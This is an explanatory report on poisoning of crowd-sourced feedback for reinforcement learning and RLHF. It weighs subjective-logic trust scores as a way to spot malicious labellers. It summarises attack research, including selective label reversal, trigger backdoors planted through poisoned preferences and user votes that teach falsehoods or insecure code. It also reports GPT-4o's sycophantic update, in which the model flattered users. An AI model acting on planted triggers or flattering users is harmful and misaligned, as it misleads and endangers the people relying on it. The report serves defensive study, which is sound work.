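# Using subjective logic to identify malicious users who poison crowd-sourced feedback for machine learning systems

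## Crowd-sourced feedback and the labellers who spoil it

Crowd-sourced feedback consists of judgements that many people, most of them unknown to the operator, supply to train a machine learning system. Some of these people answer carelessly. A few may deliberately give false answers to change what the system learns, which security researchers call poisoning. One way the operator can respond is to use subjective logic, a method of calculating with beliefs that rest on incomplete evidence, to score how far the evidence supports trusting each person. The operator can then use the scores to find bad sources and limit the damage they do.

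The literature refers to people who provide crowd-sourced feedback as trainers, advisors, annotators, raters or workers; this report calls them all labellers. There are too many of them to watch each one. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, put the image collection ImageNet at about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or about 560 annotations per worker. Large language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were also trained on substantial amounts of crowd-sourced labels. Operators once maintained quality by picking experts, supervising them and paying for good work. Ibrahim and colleagues note that these controls become harder to run and less cost-effective as the volume of data grows. Researchers therefore turned to algorithms that estimate each labeller's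 reliability from their answers.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. In many tasks the reward arrives only at the end or in a few special situations, so the agent can act for a long time without learning much. In interactive reinforcement learning, people supplement these infrequent rewards by watching the agent and judging its actions.

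In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) ask labellers to say whether each action the agent takes was the best one available. "Good" counts as a positive reward and "bad" as a negative one. They chose this binary form because it puts the least strain on labellers and because its errors are easier to correct than errors in a graded score. One of their test tasks is a ten-by-ten grid with a goal square and several cliff squares. Suppose the agent steps towards a cliff, and three of five labellers answer "bad" while two answer "good". The system has to turn these answers into a single reward, and the agent then learns from that reward as if it were correct. A wrong reward at a critical square can stop the agent from ever completing the task.

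Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already produce text. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The two answers and the labeller's choice form a preference pair. The developer uses many of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

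Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Fitting runs the calculation backwards, so if 73 of 100 labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. If ten of those 73 lie and choose B, the split becomes 63 to 37 and the fitted gap drops to 0.53, nearly halving the measured advantage of the better answer. The formula has no term that distinguishes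 the liars' choices from anyone else's.

### Four kinds of labeller

Operators can usually see only labellers' answers, so it helps to sort labellers by the pattern of those answers. For pairwise comparisons, *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accurate, noisy and systematically adversarial annotators. Labellers who disagree in good faith need a fourth category.

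Careful labellers are right much more often than chance, and their mistakes fall more or less at random. Careless labellers click through the questions or do not understand the task. They are right about half the time on a question with two options, so their answers carry almost no information.

Sincere dissenters pay attention and answer consistently, but they disagree with most of the crowd on some questions. They may agree with the majority most of the time, but their disagreements cluster on matters of taste, politics, religion or professional judgement, where the majority view may be no more correct than theirs.

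Adversarial labellers give answers they believe to be wrong. Those who do so every time are easier to handle than those who lie only on chosen items. On a two-option question, a labeller who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, provided the operator has worked out which is which and reverses the wrong labeller's answers. Now suppose a labeller answers 1,000 questions, gets 95% right when honest, and lies on 20 that matter to the attack. Their overall accuracy is about 93%, the same as that of an honest labeller who makes slightly more mistakes. The lies also resemble sincere dissent, because both depart from the majority on a small cluster of questions and the answers do not reveal the labeller's motive.

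How often each kind turns up depends on the platform and on what an attacker stands to gain. Some evidence comes from Chorus, a conversational assistant whose replies came from Mechanical Turk workers. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports on the first month after Chorus opened to the public in May 2016, when 59 users held 320 conversations. Workers proposed replies and voted on one another's proposals, and a reply normally went out once 40% of the workers present supported it. Workers who seemed to give faulty or abusive answers deliberately were extremely rare, with only two incidents found even when internal tests were counted. Spam was a more familiar problem. One worker filled the shared notes with the letter "a" 50 times and the letter "d" 30 times, and others voted for nearly every message, which let poor replies through. Workers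 also disagreed in good faith, as when a user asked who should be the Democratic presidential nominee and received both Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton as answers.

The Chorus deployment, with two incidents in a month, supports a modest prior that on ordinary paid work, a labeller with a poor record is more likely to be careless than hostile. The low count should not reassure anyone who runs a reward model. A worker who sabotaged Chorus gained only a moment's amusement, whereas someone who manipulates the reward of a widely used system might gain much more. The sabotage the researchers found was also easy to notice, such as insults and a joke video sent in reply to a database question, and a competent saboteur would avoid both.

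### Why there is seldom an answer key

All this is harder when the operator cannot check the answers. That is generally the case in interactive reinforcement learning, where people are asked for feedback because the reward is missing. Sometimes a right answer exists but comes too late to help. *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (Guo, 2023), a doctoral thesis that extends the Southampton work, gives the example of a loan, which advisors must recommend for or against long before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay.

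Other questions may have no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point to medical diagnosis, sentiment analysis and the evaluation of art as fields where labels can be fairly subjective. Preferences between two chatbot answers are often subjective too. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, observe that theoretical work on RLHF often assumes that labels consistently reflect one true objective, while practical feedback comes from several sources that differ in systematic and lasting ways. If so, a labeller can persistently disagree with the fitted reward without making a mistake.

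Operators sometimes have a limited set of questions with known answers, which they can mix in with the real ones. Beyond that set, they have to judge labellers against one another, which works only if most of the crowd deserves some trust. Guo and colleagues assume that more than half of their trainers are more accurate than chance, which researchers call the honest-majority assumption. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But if three of the five coordinate, they control the majority answer and make the two honest labellers look unreliable. Even without coordination, Guo warns, advisors who are right less than half the time can distort the estimates of everyone's trustworthiness.

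### Subjective logic, and a claim about malicious users

An operator who cannot check the answers will at first know very little about any given labeller, and an ordinary probability represents that uncertainty poorly. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) gives the example of 0.5, which properly means that a statement is as likely to be true as false, but which people also use when they have no idea. A labeller who has answered 400 questions and got half of them right would score 0.5, and so would one who joined this morning. They call for different treatment because the first is known to be useless, while the second might turn out to be excellent.

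Subjective logic distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence for or against trusting someone. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, developed it from the late 1990s onwards as an extension of probabilistic logic. Its basic unit is the opinion, which divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Uncertainty represents missing evidence and shrinks as evidence accumulates. An opinion also includes a base rate, the trust that a newcomer gets before any evidence arrives. An operator can combine these values into a single trust score when a calculation needs one and still see how much evidence supports it.

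Guo, Norman and Gerding brought the method to reinforcement learning with several trainers in 2022. Their system holds an opinion about each trainer, weighs the trainer's feedback by the resulting trust score, and revises the opinion after each decision. (The opinion belongs to the system and concerns the labeller. Dagenais and David use subjective logic the other way round, to express an advisor's own opinion about the task.)

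Guo and colleagues give three reasons for choosing subjective logic: it quantifies both trust and the uncertainty of that trust, it combines well with Bayesian decision methods, and it can "identify malicious users to defend against attacks". They cite no source for the third claim, and neither of their experiments is designed to test it.

In the first experiment, 50 simulated trainers each had a 10% chance of answering any given one of 1,000 two-option questions. Each trainer had a fixed probability of being right, and the researchers varied the spread of these probabilities and their average, which ranged from 0.51 to 1. At the widest spreads and lowest averages, a good share of the trainers must have been wrong more often than right, so the simulation did contain something like a constant liar. But these trainers made errors independently and at a steady rate, on questions selected by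 chance. None of them built up trust before lying, saved their lies for questions that mattered, or coordinated with others. The second experiment put five simulated trainers of the same kind into the grid with the cliffs. Neither experiment used human labellers or preference pairs, although the same calculations would work for a choice between two answers.

The claim is plausible for trainers who lie consistently. If a trainer's answers repeatedly disagree with the combined verdict of an honest majority, evidence against the trainer accumulates and the trust score falls. The score also falls for an incompetent trainer and can fall for a sincere dissenter, so a low score identifies an unreliable source but does not show whether that source is malicious. Guo's thesis of the following year is more restrained when explaining the choice of method. That explanation lists two properties, the direct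 measure of uncertainty and the freedom to set a cautious base rate, and does not mention malicious users.

Turning the idea into a working defence involves a sequence of tasks:

1. Learn the attacks: what someone could gain from false feedback, and which false answers would do the most harm.
2. Build the score that converts a labeller's record into an opinion.
3. Find evidence to feed the score, from questions with known answers where these exist and from agreement among labellers where they do not.
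4. Combine the feedback into one reward or label, and update each labeller's trust in light of the result.
5. Decide how low a score must fall, and on how much evidence, before the operator flags a labeller as malicious.
6. Choose what to do with the answers of labellers who have lost trust, including answers the system has already learned from.
7. Anticipate evasion by attackers who earn trust before they lie, open new accounts or work in groups.
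8. Test the defence against attackers who do those things.

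## How bad feedback corrupts a learned reward

A false label shifts the reward model's scores in the wrong direction, and those scores then guide the language model's training. Labellers take no part in that training, so an error that a few people introduced into the reward model can affect answers to questions none of them saw.

The second stage also makes the attack harder. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts far from its starting point, so a small error in the scores may not change the model's behaviour. The attacker also has no direct control over the answers the model produces during training. As a result, some attacks that easily corrupt a reward model have much less effect on the finished system.

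Some attacks require more knowledge of the system than others. Answering at random or always lying requires none. An attacker who wants to change one behaviour has to know which pairs affect it. Planting a trigger or voting on a deployed assistant requires less knowledge than that, but the attacker usually needs to write prompts as well as judge answers.

### Random answers and constant reversal

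Let p be the share of honest labellers who prefer answer A to answer B, and suppose that a fraction e of all labels comes from people who answer at random. The expected share of labels for A is then

(1 − e)p + e/2

If those people instead always choose the answer they think is worse, the expected share is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from each expression gives A's margin over an even split. Random answers multiply the margin from honest labels by (1 − e), and constant reversal multiplies it by (1 − 2e). With p at 0.73 and e at 0.1, the fitted Bradley-Terry gap falls from about 1 to 0.88 under random answers and to 0.77 under constant reversal, so A stays ahead in both cases. People who always reverse their answers would need to supply more than half the labels to put B ahead, and in a large crowd, people who answer at random could not do so whatever their number.

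Smaller gaps still do some harm. If the developer leaves the penalty for drifting unchanged, a weaker reward changes the language model less, so it learns the right behavior too weakly. Small groups are also more vulnerable than the formulas imply. When five people judge an action, as in the grid with the cliffs, two people who always lie can produce a wrong majority if just one honest person makes a mistake.

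A labeller score copes well with both patterns, because each shows up across the person's whole record.

### Reversing chosen pairs

An attacker with a specific aim can leave most labels unchanged. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model write longer answers, which would cost its users money because providers commonly charge by length. They trained LLaMA-7B on a public collection of about 330,000 preference pairs, labeled to show which answer is less harmful, after reversing 5% of the labels.

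RankPoison, the method of Wang and colleagues, chooses which labels to reverse in three steps. It starts with pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one, since reversing those labels rewards length. It then keeps the pairs whose two answers get almost equal scores from an uncorrupted reward model. From these it takes the pairs with the largest difference in length. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also reversed labels at random among the pairs that passed the first step.

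| Training labels | Average answer length, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversals | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% reversed, random choice | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% reversed, RankPoison's choice | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The second step matters most to a defender. Honest labellers probably disagree on pairs with nearly equal scores, so a false answer there looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. When Wang and colleagues left that step out, answers grew to 116 tokens on average, but 16.7% of them were harmful, which an operator would be more likely to notice. With the step in place, the reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. The share of harmful answers still rose by a third, so Wang and colleagues are generous in describing safety as well preserved.

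The attack also worked with a feature other than length. When the researchers reversed 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

An attacker who wants to promote one particular answer can succeed with far fewer reversals. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, reversed the labels of pairs whose losing answer resembled the target. On a 30,000-pair version of the same safety data, the target was the answer that the clean reward model had scored lowest. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate against a LLaMA-7B reward model and barely changed overall test accuracy.

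The attack also affected the language model. After reinforcement learning, the model chose a randomly selected target answer in 93% of cases when the attack had reversed 1% of the labels, and in 99% of cases when it had reversed 5%. Without an attack, it chose that answer in less than 1% of cases.

The 0.3% result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. It comes from a single run, and Wu and colleagues explain that the dataset reuses a limited set of prompts and responses, so it contains many near-copies of any target. In three simulated robot-control tasks, reversing 10% of the labels gave success rates of about 90% in one task and just over 50% in the other two.

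Access is another limitation. RankPoison searches the whole dataset for the best labels to reverse, but a hired labeller sees only the pairs that the operator assigns. Wu and colleagues also consider attackers who know only part of the data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who can change only the labels, which it calls arguably the most realistic case. Given one poisoned dataset, it shows how to find another that produces the same reward function with fewer reversals, which would leave fewer suspicious labels in each attacker's record. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses label reversals against direct preference optimization, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of that method meant to withstand a limited number of reversals.

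### Why three reversals in a hundred are hard to see

Suppose a labeller reverses 3 answers out of 100 and answers the rest correctly. They are still right 97% of the time, which is probably better than most honest labellers. An operator who weights labellers by overall accuracy will therefore give the three false answers extra weight.

Few labellers are perfect, so suppose one is right 95% of the time when honest. Reversing three labels in 100 lowers the expected figure to about 92%. An honest labeller with the same ability would still get 92 or fewer of 100 labels right about one time in eight, by chance. An operator who treated that result as proof of malice would accuse many innocent people.

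The difference is even harder to see in preference data, because the operator has no list of right answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the clean reward model matched only about 70% of the test labels. If an honest labeller agrees with such a model on 70 pairs out of 100, reversing three labels at random lowers the expected number of agreements to just under 69. Chance alone routinely moves that number by four or five in either direction. If the labeller reverses only toss-ups, where honest people would agree with the model half the time, the expected number does not change.

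The three reversals might make up most of this labeller's answers on the attacker's topic. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because it averages them with 97 honest answers on other topics.

Lying this rarely limits what each account can achieve. If attackers supply 10% of all labels and reverse 3 in every 100, they corrupt 0.3% of the dataset, the share that was enough in Wu and colleagues' strongest result. For a dataset of 30,000 labels, this would take 30 accounts answering 100 questions each. But the accounts would have to choose the 90 labels to reverse from the 3,000 pairs they see, while Wu and colleagues could choose theirs from the full set. To corrupt 5% of the dataset, as RankPoison does, the same accounts would have to reverse half their answers, and their records would look no better than random clicking. A score based on overall accuracy does not stop selective reversal, but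 an attacker may have to recruit more accounts or settle for a smaller effect.

It is unclear how well this works in practice, because neither group of researchers assigned the false labels to individual labellers. They measured how much false feedback it takes to cause harm, but not how suspicious the people supplying it would look.

### Triggers planted through feedback

A trigger is a word or phrase that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a labeller who both writes prompts and judges the answers. This labeller writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to favour harmless answers to ordinary prompts and harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger. If the developer reuses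 the labellers' prompts for reinforcement learning, some of them will contain the trigger, and the language model will earn a high reward for complying with those harmful requests.

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of harmlessness judgements from the AI company Anthropic. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. At 4% poisoned data, accuracy fell to around 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger held steady even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

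Passing the trigger on to the finished language model required poisoning about 5% of the data, ten times the share that had damaged the reward model. Smaller shares worked when training ran for more rounds or when the attacker kept to a single harmful topic.

This attack takes little knowledge. Poisoning randomly chosen conversations damaged the reward model about as much as poisoning the most harmful ones, and every trigger the researchers tried worked, including a single dollar sign. The labeller's control over the prompt matters more. In Anthropic's data, the person who wrote each prompt also ranked the two answers, so nobody else could contradict a false ranking, and a score based on agreement between labellers would have no evidence to use. Rando and Tramèr suggest that having a second person rank the answers could make the process more robust.

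An attacker can also use a trigger without writing any prompts. Wang and colleagues reversed labels only on questions containing "How", so an operator searching the data for strange strings would find none. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70.2% of questions starting with that word and to 54.4% of other prompts.

More recent work has found another gap between the preferences a model learns from poisoned data and its behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes direct preference optimization with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. Before training, a Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% of comparisons, and a Qwen model did so in 1.3%. After training, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%, yet the attack succeeded in only 30% of held-out tests on Pythia and 7% on Qwen. This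 may be because this kind of training makes one answer more probable relative to the other, which can happen while both remain unlikely. A defender who checks only the learned preferences would overestimate the damage to the model's behaviour.

### Votes on a deployed assistant

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on these ratings. Anyone with an account can then act as a labeller. They can choose the prompts and decide which answers to reward, but they cannot write the assistant's answers.

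Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an attacker's votes are enough to teach a model something false. Their simulated attacker asks the assistant to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. The developer later trains on the votes. If the effect generalizes beyond the attacker's prompt, the model will repeat the falsehood to people who ask a plain question.

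The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, and 2,000 pieces of feedback, of which 200 were poisoned. The training method, KTO, learns from individual good-or-bad votes and doesn't need paired responses. In one test, the attacker promoted an invented animal called a wag. When asked to choose between two statements about it, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question that ordinary users would ask. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. A short general-knowledge test showed no meaningful loss of ability.

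The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 pieces of feedback, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of open-ended answers were false. The exception was insecure code. After the standard attack with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs switched off a check that protects internet connections from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overriding what it has learned.

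The training method also made a large difference. The model trained with direct preference optimization chose the false statement about the invented animal in 11% of two-option tests and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

The most worrying finding for an operator is that the attack's success in the financial-news test depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes and much less on their share of the total. A hundred false votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still gave a success rate of 73% when the model chose between two statements. Honest labels outweighed false ones in the earlier calculation because everyone judged the same pair, but votes about recipes and homework do not correct votes about the stock market. They also provide no disagreement from which to score the attacker, so a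 larger crowd is a defence only if some of its members judge the same material as the attacker.

Hillel and colleagues did not attack a live product, and commercial developers may filter feedback in ways that outsiders cannot test. But user votes have helped make a commercial model worse even without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept this behaviour in check. Most internal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.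 The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The voters may all have been sincere, in which case a search for malicious labellers would have found none.

Users have also deliberately abused systems through conversation rather than votes. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive messages after trolls interacted with it. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

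Voting leaderboards are a closer parallel. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed language models, and the site turns their votes into a ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities estimated that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. They tested this on an offline copy and worked with the site's developers to make such attacks more expensive. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier test on the live site, in which other researchers sent 100 automated queries on 13 October 2024, got past the bot detection and submitted a vote. In their offline tests, models' ranks changed substantially when 10% of votes were adversarial.

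A few votes can change a ranking when the leading scores are close. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes, a user had preferred a much lower-ranked model to the leader. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more robust, but removing 92 of its 3,355 judgements still changed the top-ranked model.

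The leaderboard studies show that manipulation is feasible, but they do not identify a company or user who did it for gain. None of this work documents a malicious user who changed a deployed assistant through its feedback buttons.

### When the attacker controls the platform or the data

A labeller's score is reliable only if the recorded answers are the ones the labeller gave, and whoever runs the platform can change them. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagined a developer who wants to reduce hate speech and uploads honest preference data to a training service. The service secretly uses a classifier to find the relevant pairs, then reverses their labels before training the reward model.

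Entezami and Naseh tested this on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's public data, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to the classifier. Reversing every targeted label lowered the accuracy of a small reward model based on DistilBERT from 65.7% to 59.1%, and of one based on GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%. They then used the corrupted reward models to train three sizes of GPT-2. With the DistilBERT reward model, reversing a quarter of the targeted labels, or about 6% of all the data, was enough to change the language models' behaviour significantly. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers used a clean reward model instead of people to judge the answers, so the results are better evidence that reversed labels do damage than of how much they do.

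In this example, the labellers were honest and the platform altered their answers. Suppose several people had judged each pair and the operator calculated their scores from the altered records. The labellers would seem to contradict one another if the platform had reversed only some answers, and to agree on the wrong choice if it had reversed them all. The scores would not identify the platform as the source in either case. Comparing the training data with a copy of the original answers could reveal the tampering.

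An attacker who supplies the material for labelling can do harm without changing any labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) presents an attack on models that handle both images and text. The attack makes imperceptible changes to the images and leaves the preference labels valid, but training on these pairs can still teach the model the attacker's preference. Because every label is correct, every labeller could pass even a perfect accuracy check.

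Attackers can also do harm by controlling the data a developer uses for checking. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines a system that has no reward model and improves by rewriting its own instructions in response to feedback. Poisoned feedback repeatedly led it to draft rules containing the attacker's trigger and the exact response the attacker wanted. None of these drafts replaced the existing instructions when the examples used to validate new rules were clean. In runs with 5%, 10% or 20% of the validation examples poisoned, such a rule was adopted and remained. An operator who draws training and test labels from the same unvetted crowd runs a similar risk.

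Some systems avoid preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to training in which a fixed rule scores each answer, for example by checking it against a verifiable result. This leaves an attacker no preference labels to poison, although untrusted computers that generate the answers could still corrupt the training. The approach works only for tasks whose answers a rule can check, so developers still depend on people to judge tone, helpfulness or taste.

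## Turning a labeller's record into a subjective-logic opinion

Developers can keep two running totals for each labeller. Alpha is the evidence that the labeller gives right answers, and beta is the evidence that they give wrong ones. These are ordinary counts if the developers have an answer key. Otherwise, the developers have to estimate them by comparing labellers with one another, and the totals may include fractions.

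Guo and colleagues convert the totals into an opinion with three formulas:

b = alpha / (alpha + beta + 2)

d = beta / (alpha + beta + 2)

u = 2 / (alpha + beta + 2)

Here b is belief, d is disbelief and u is uncertainty. The base rate, a, which the operator sets between 0 and 1, determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the labeller's favour in the trust score:

trust = b + a·u

Suppose a labeller has answered ten checked questions, eight of them correctly. The divisor is 12, so belief is 8/12, disbelief is 2/12 and uncertainty is 2/12. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the uncertainty counts as trust, which gives 8/12 + 1/12, or 0.75. The table applies the same base rate to three other records.

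| Labeller | Right | Wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Careless | 5 | 5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Adversary | 2 | 14 | 0.111 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.167 |

The newcomer and the careless labeller have the same trust score, but the newcomer's is much more uncertain, so the next answer moves it further. One right answer raises the newcomer's trust from 0.5 to 0.667, but the careless labeller's only to 0.538. An operator might reasonably send the newcomer more checked questions and stop paying the careless labeller.

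Uncertainty depends on how many questions a labeller has answered, not on how good the answers are. The careful and careless labellers both have an uncertainty of 0.167 because both have answered ten questions. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes vacuity, a lack of evidence, from dissonance, conflict within the evidence. The careless labeller's record has low vacuity but high dissonance.

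The adversary's record does not prove malice either, because an honest person who misunderstood which button meant "better" could produce a record that yields the same opinion.

### The prior weight and the base rate

The 2 in the formulas is the prior weight, which sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks. With a weight of 2, uncertainty falls to 0.5 after two answers, 0.1 after 18 and 0.01 after 198.

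Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, derive the form of the formulas from four requirements. Belief and disbelief must have the same ratio as the right and wrong answers. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty must add up to 1. Uncertainty must be 1 when there is no evidence, and it must approach 0 as evidence grows without limit. They conclude that the divisor must be the total evidence plus some positive constant.

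The conclusion needs one more assumption. A divisor that exceeded the total evidence by a slowly growing amount, such as 1 plus the square root of the total, would also meet all four requirements. A constant is still the natural choice, because it lets the prior act like a fixed number of imaginary answers. The trust formula is equivalent to

trust = (alpha + 2a) / (alpha + beta + 2)

so the operator in effect starts each labeller with two imaginary answers, of which 2a are right.

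The requirements do not determine the size of the constant. Jøsang's draft book *Subjective Logic* (2013) normally sets it to 2 because, at a base rate of 0.5, this makes every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely before any evidence arrives. An operator who wanted scores to change more slowly could use a larger constant. With 10 instead of 2, the careful labeller's trust would be 13/20, or 0.65.

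Jøsang explains the base rate with the example of a patient who walks into a clinic. A doctor who knows nothing and treats "infected" and "not infected" as equally likely would put the chance of disease at 50%. Statistics on the local population would give a much better starting figure. Similarly, an operator whose past newcomers were right about 80% of the time could start new labellers at 0.8, or lower if the operator suspected that an attacker was opening accounts.

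The choice of base rate matters most when evidence is scarce. Jøsang's lecture slides *Subjective Logic* (2016) include an opinion with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and base rate 0.9, which gives a score of 0.76. That opinion corresponds to two right answers and one wrong one, a record that would score 0.6 at a base rate of 0.5. After 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the scores at the two base rates are 0.668 and 0.666. A high base rate therefore mainly helps newcomers, including an attacker who has just opened an account.

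### The Beta distribution behind the trust score

The Beta distribution is a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record. It describes uncertainty about a probability, in this case the chance that a labeller's next answer is right. Textbooks also call its two parameters alpha and beta, but the textbook versions include the prior as well as the evidence.

An operator who begins with no reason to prefer any accuracy over another starts from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution. After alpha right answers and beta wrong ones, Bayes' rule turns this into Beta(alpha + 1, beta + 1). The mean of that distribution is

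(alpha + 1) / (alpha + beta + 2)

Setting a to 0.5 in the trust formula produces the same expression, so the two methods give the same result for every record. For example, the careful labeller's distribution is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. For other base rates, the matching distribution is Beta(alpha + 2a, beta + 2(1 − a)).

One could therefore object that subjective logic only renames Beta statistics. In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014) make a similar complaint about what it borrows from Dempster-Shafer theory, an older mathematical treatment of evidence. They point out that the older theory already had a name for disbelief, "doubt", and a formula for turning beliefs into a single probability. They add that one of the three parts of an opinion is redundant, since any two determine the third. Jøsang acknowledges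 in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* that his framework uses elements of Dempster-Shafer theory.

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) calculated the reputations of online traders directly from Beta distributions, without using subjective-logic opinions.

Subjective logic makes uncertainty explicit, which is convenient but adds no information to the Beta distribution. The newcomer's Beta(1, 1) and the careless labeller's Beta(6, 6) have the same mean but different spreads, so a statistician can tell them apart just as easily.

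The uncertainty figure shows how far the trust score would move if the operator changed the base rate from 0 to 1. The careless labeller has a belief of 0.417 and an uncertainty of 0.167, so their trust score could range from 0.417 to 0.583. This is easy to misread as the likely range of their accuracy. That range is wider, since the central 95% of Beta(6, 6) runs from about 0.23 to 0.77.

The adjustable base rate does not distinguish the methods either, because a statistician can choose a different Beta prior.

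Dezert and colleagues also object that Jøsang's translation between opinions and Beta distributions has changed over the years. Under his 1997 version, the careful labeller's opinion would correspond to Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.714. Under the later version, it corresponds to Beta(9, 3). They also note that the later translation cannot always be reversed. Beta(9, 3) could come from eight right answers and two wrong ones at a base rate of 0.5, or from nine right and one wrong at a base rate of 0. Mixing formulas from different papers could cause errors, but an operator can avoid these problems by keeping to one version and fixing the base rate in advance.

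Anything subjective logic adds to Beta statistics must come from its rules for combining opinions. Two of these rules matter for scoring labellers. Cumulative fusion merges separate records, and trust discounting weakens a second-hand report according to how much its source is trusted.

### Merging separate records

Suppose a labeller gave eight right answers and two wrong ones on one project, then four right and two wrong on another project for the same company. Cumulative fusion adds the evidence, giving 12 right and four wrong. The merged opinion has belief 0.667, disbelief 0.222 and uncertainty 0.111, with a trust score of 0.722 at a base rate of 0.5.

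A company that had kept only the two opinions could get the same result without the counts:

b = (b1·u2 + b2·u1) / (u1 + u2 − u1·u2)

u = u1·u2 / (u1 + u2 − u1·u2)

Each project's belief and disbelief are multiplied by the other project's uncertainty, so the record with more evidence has more influence.

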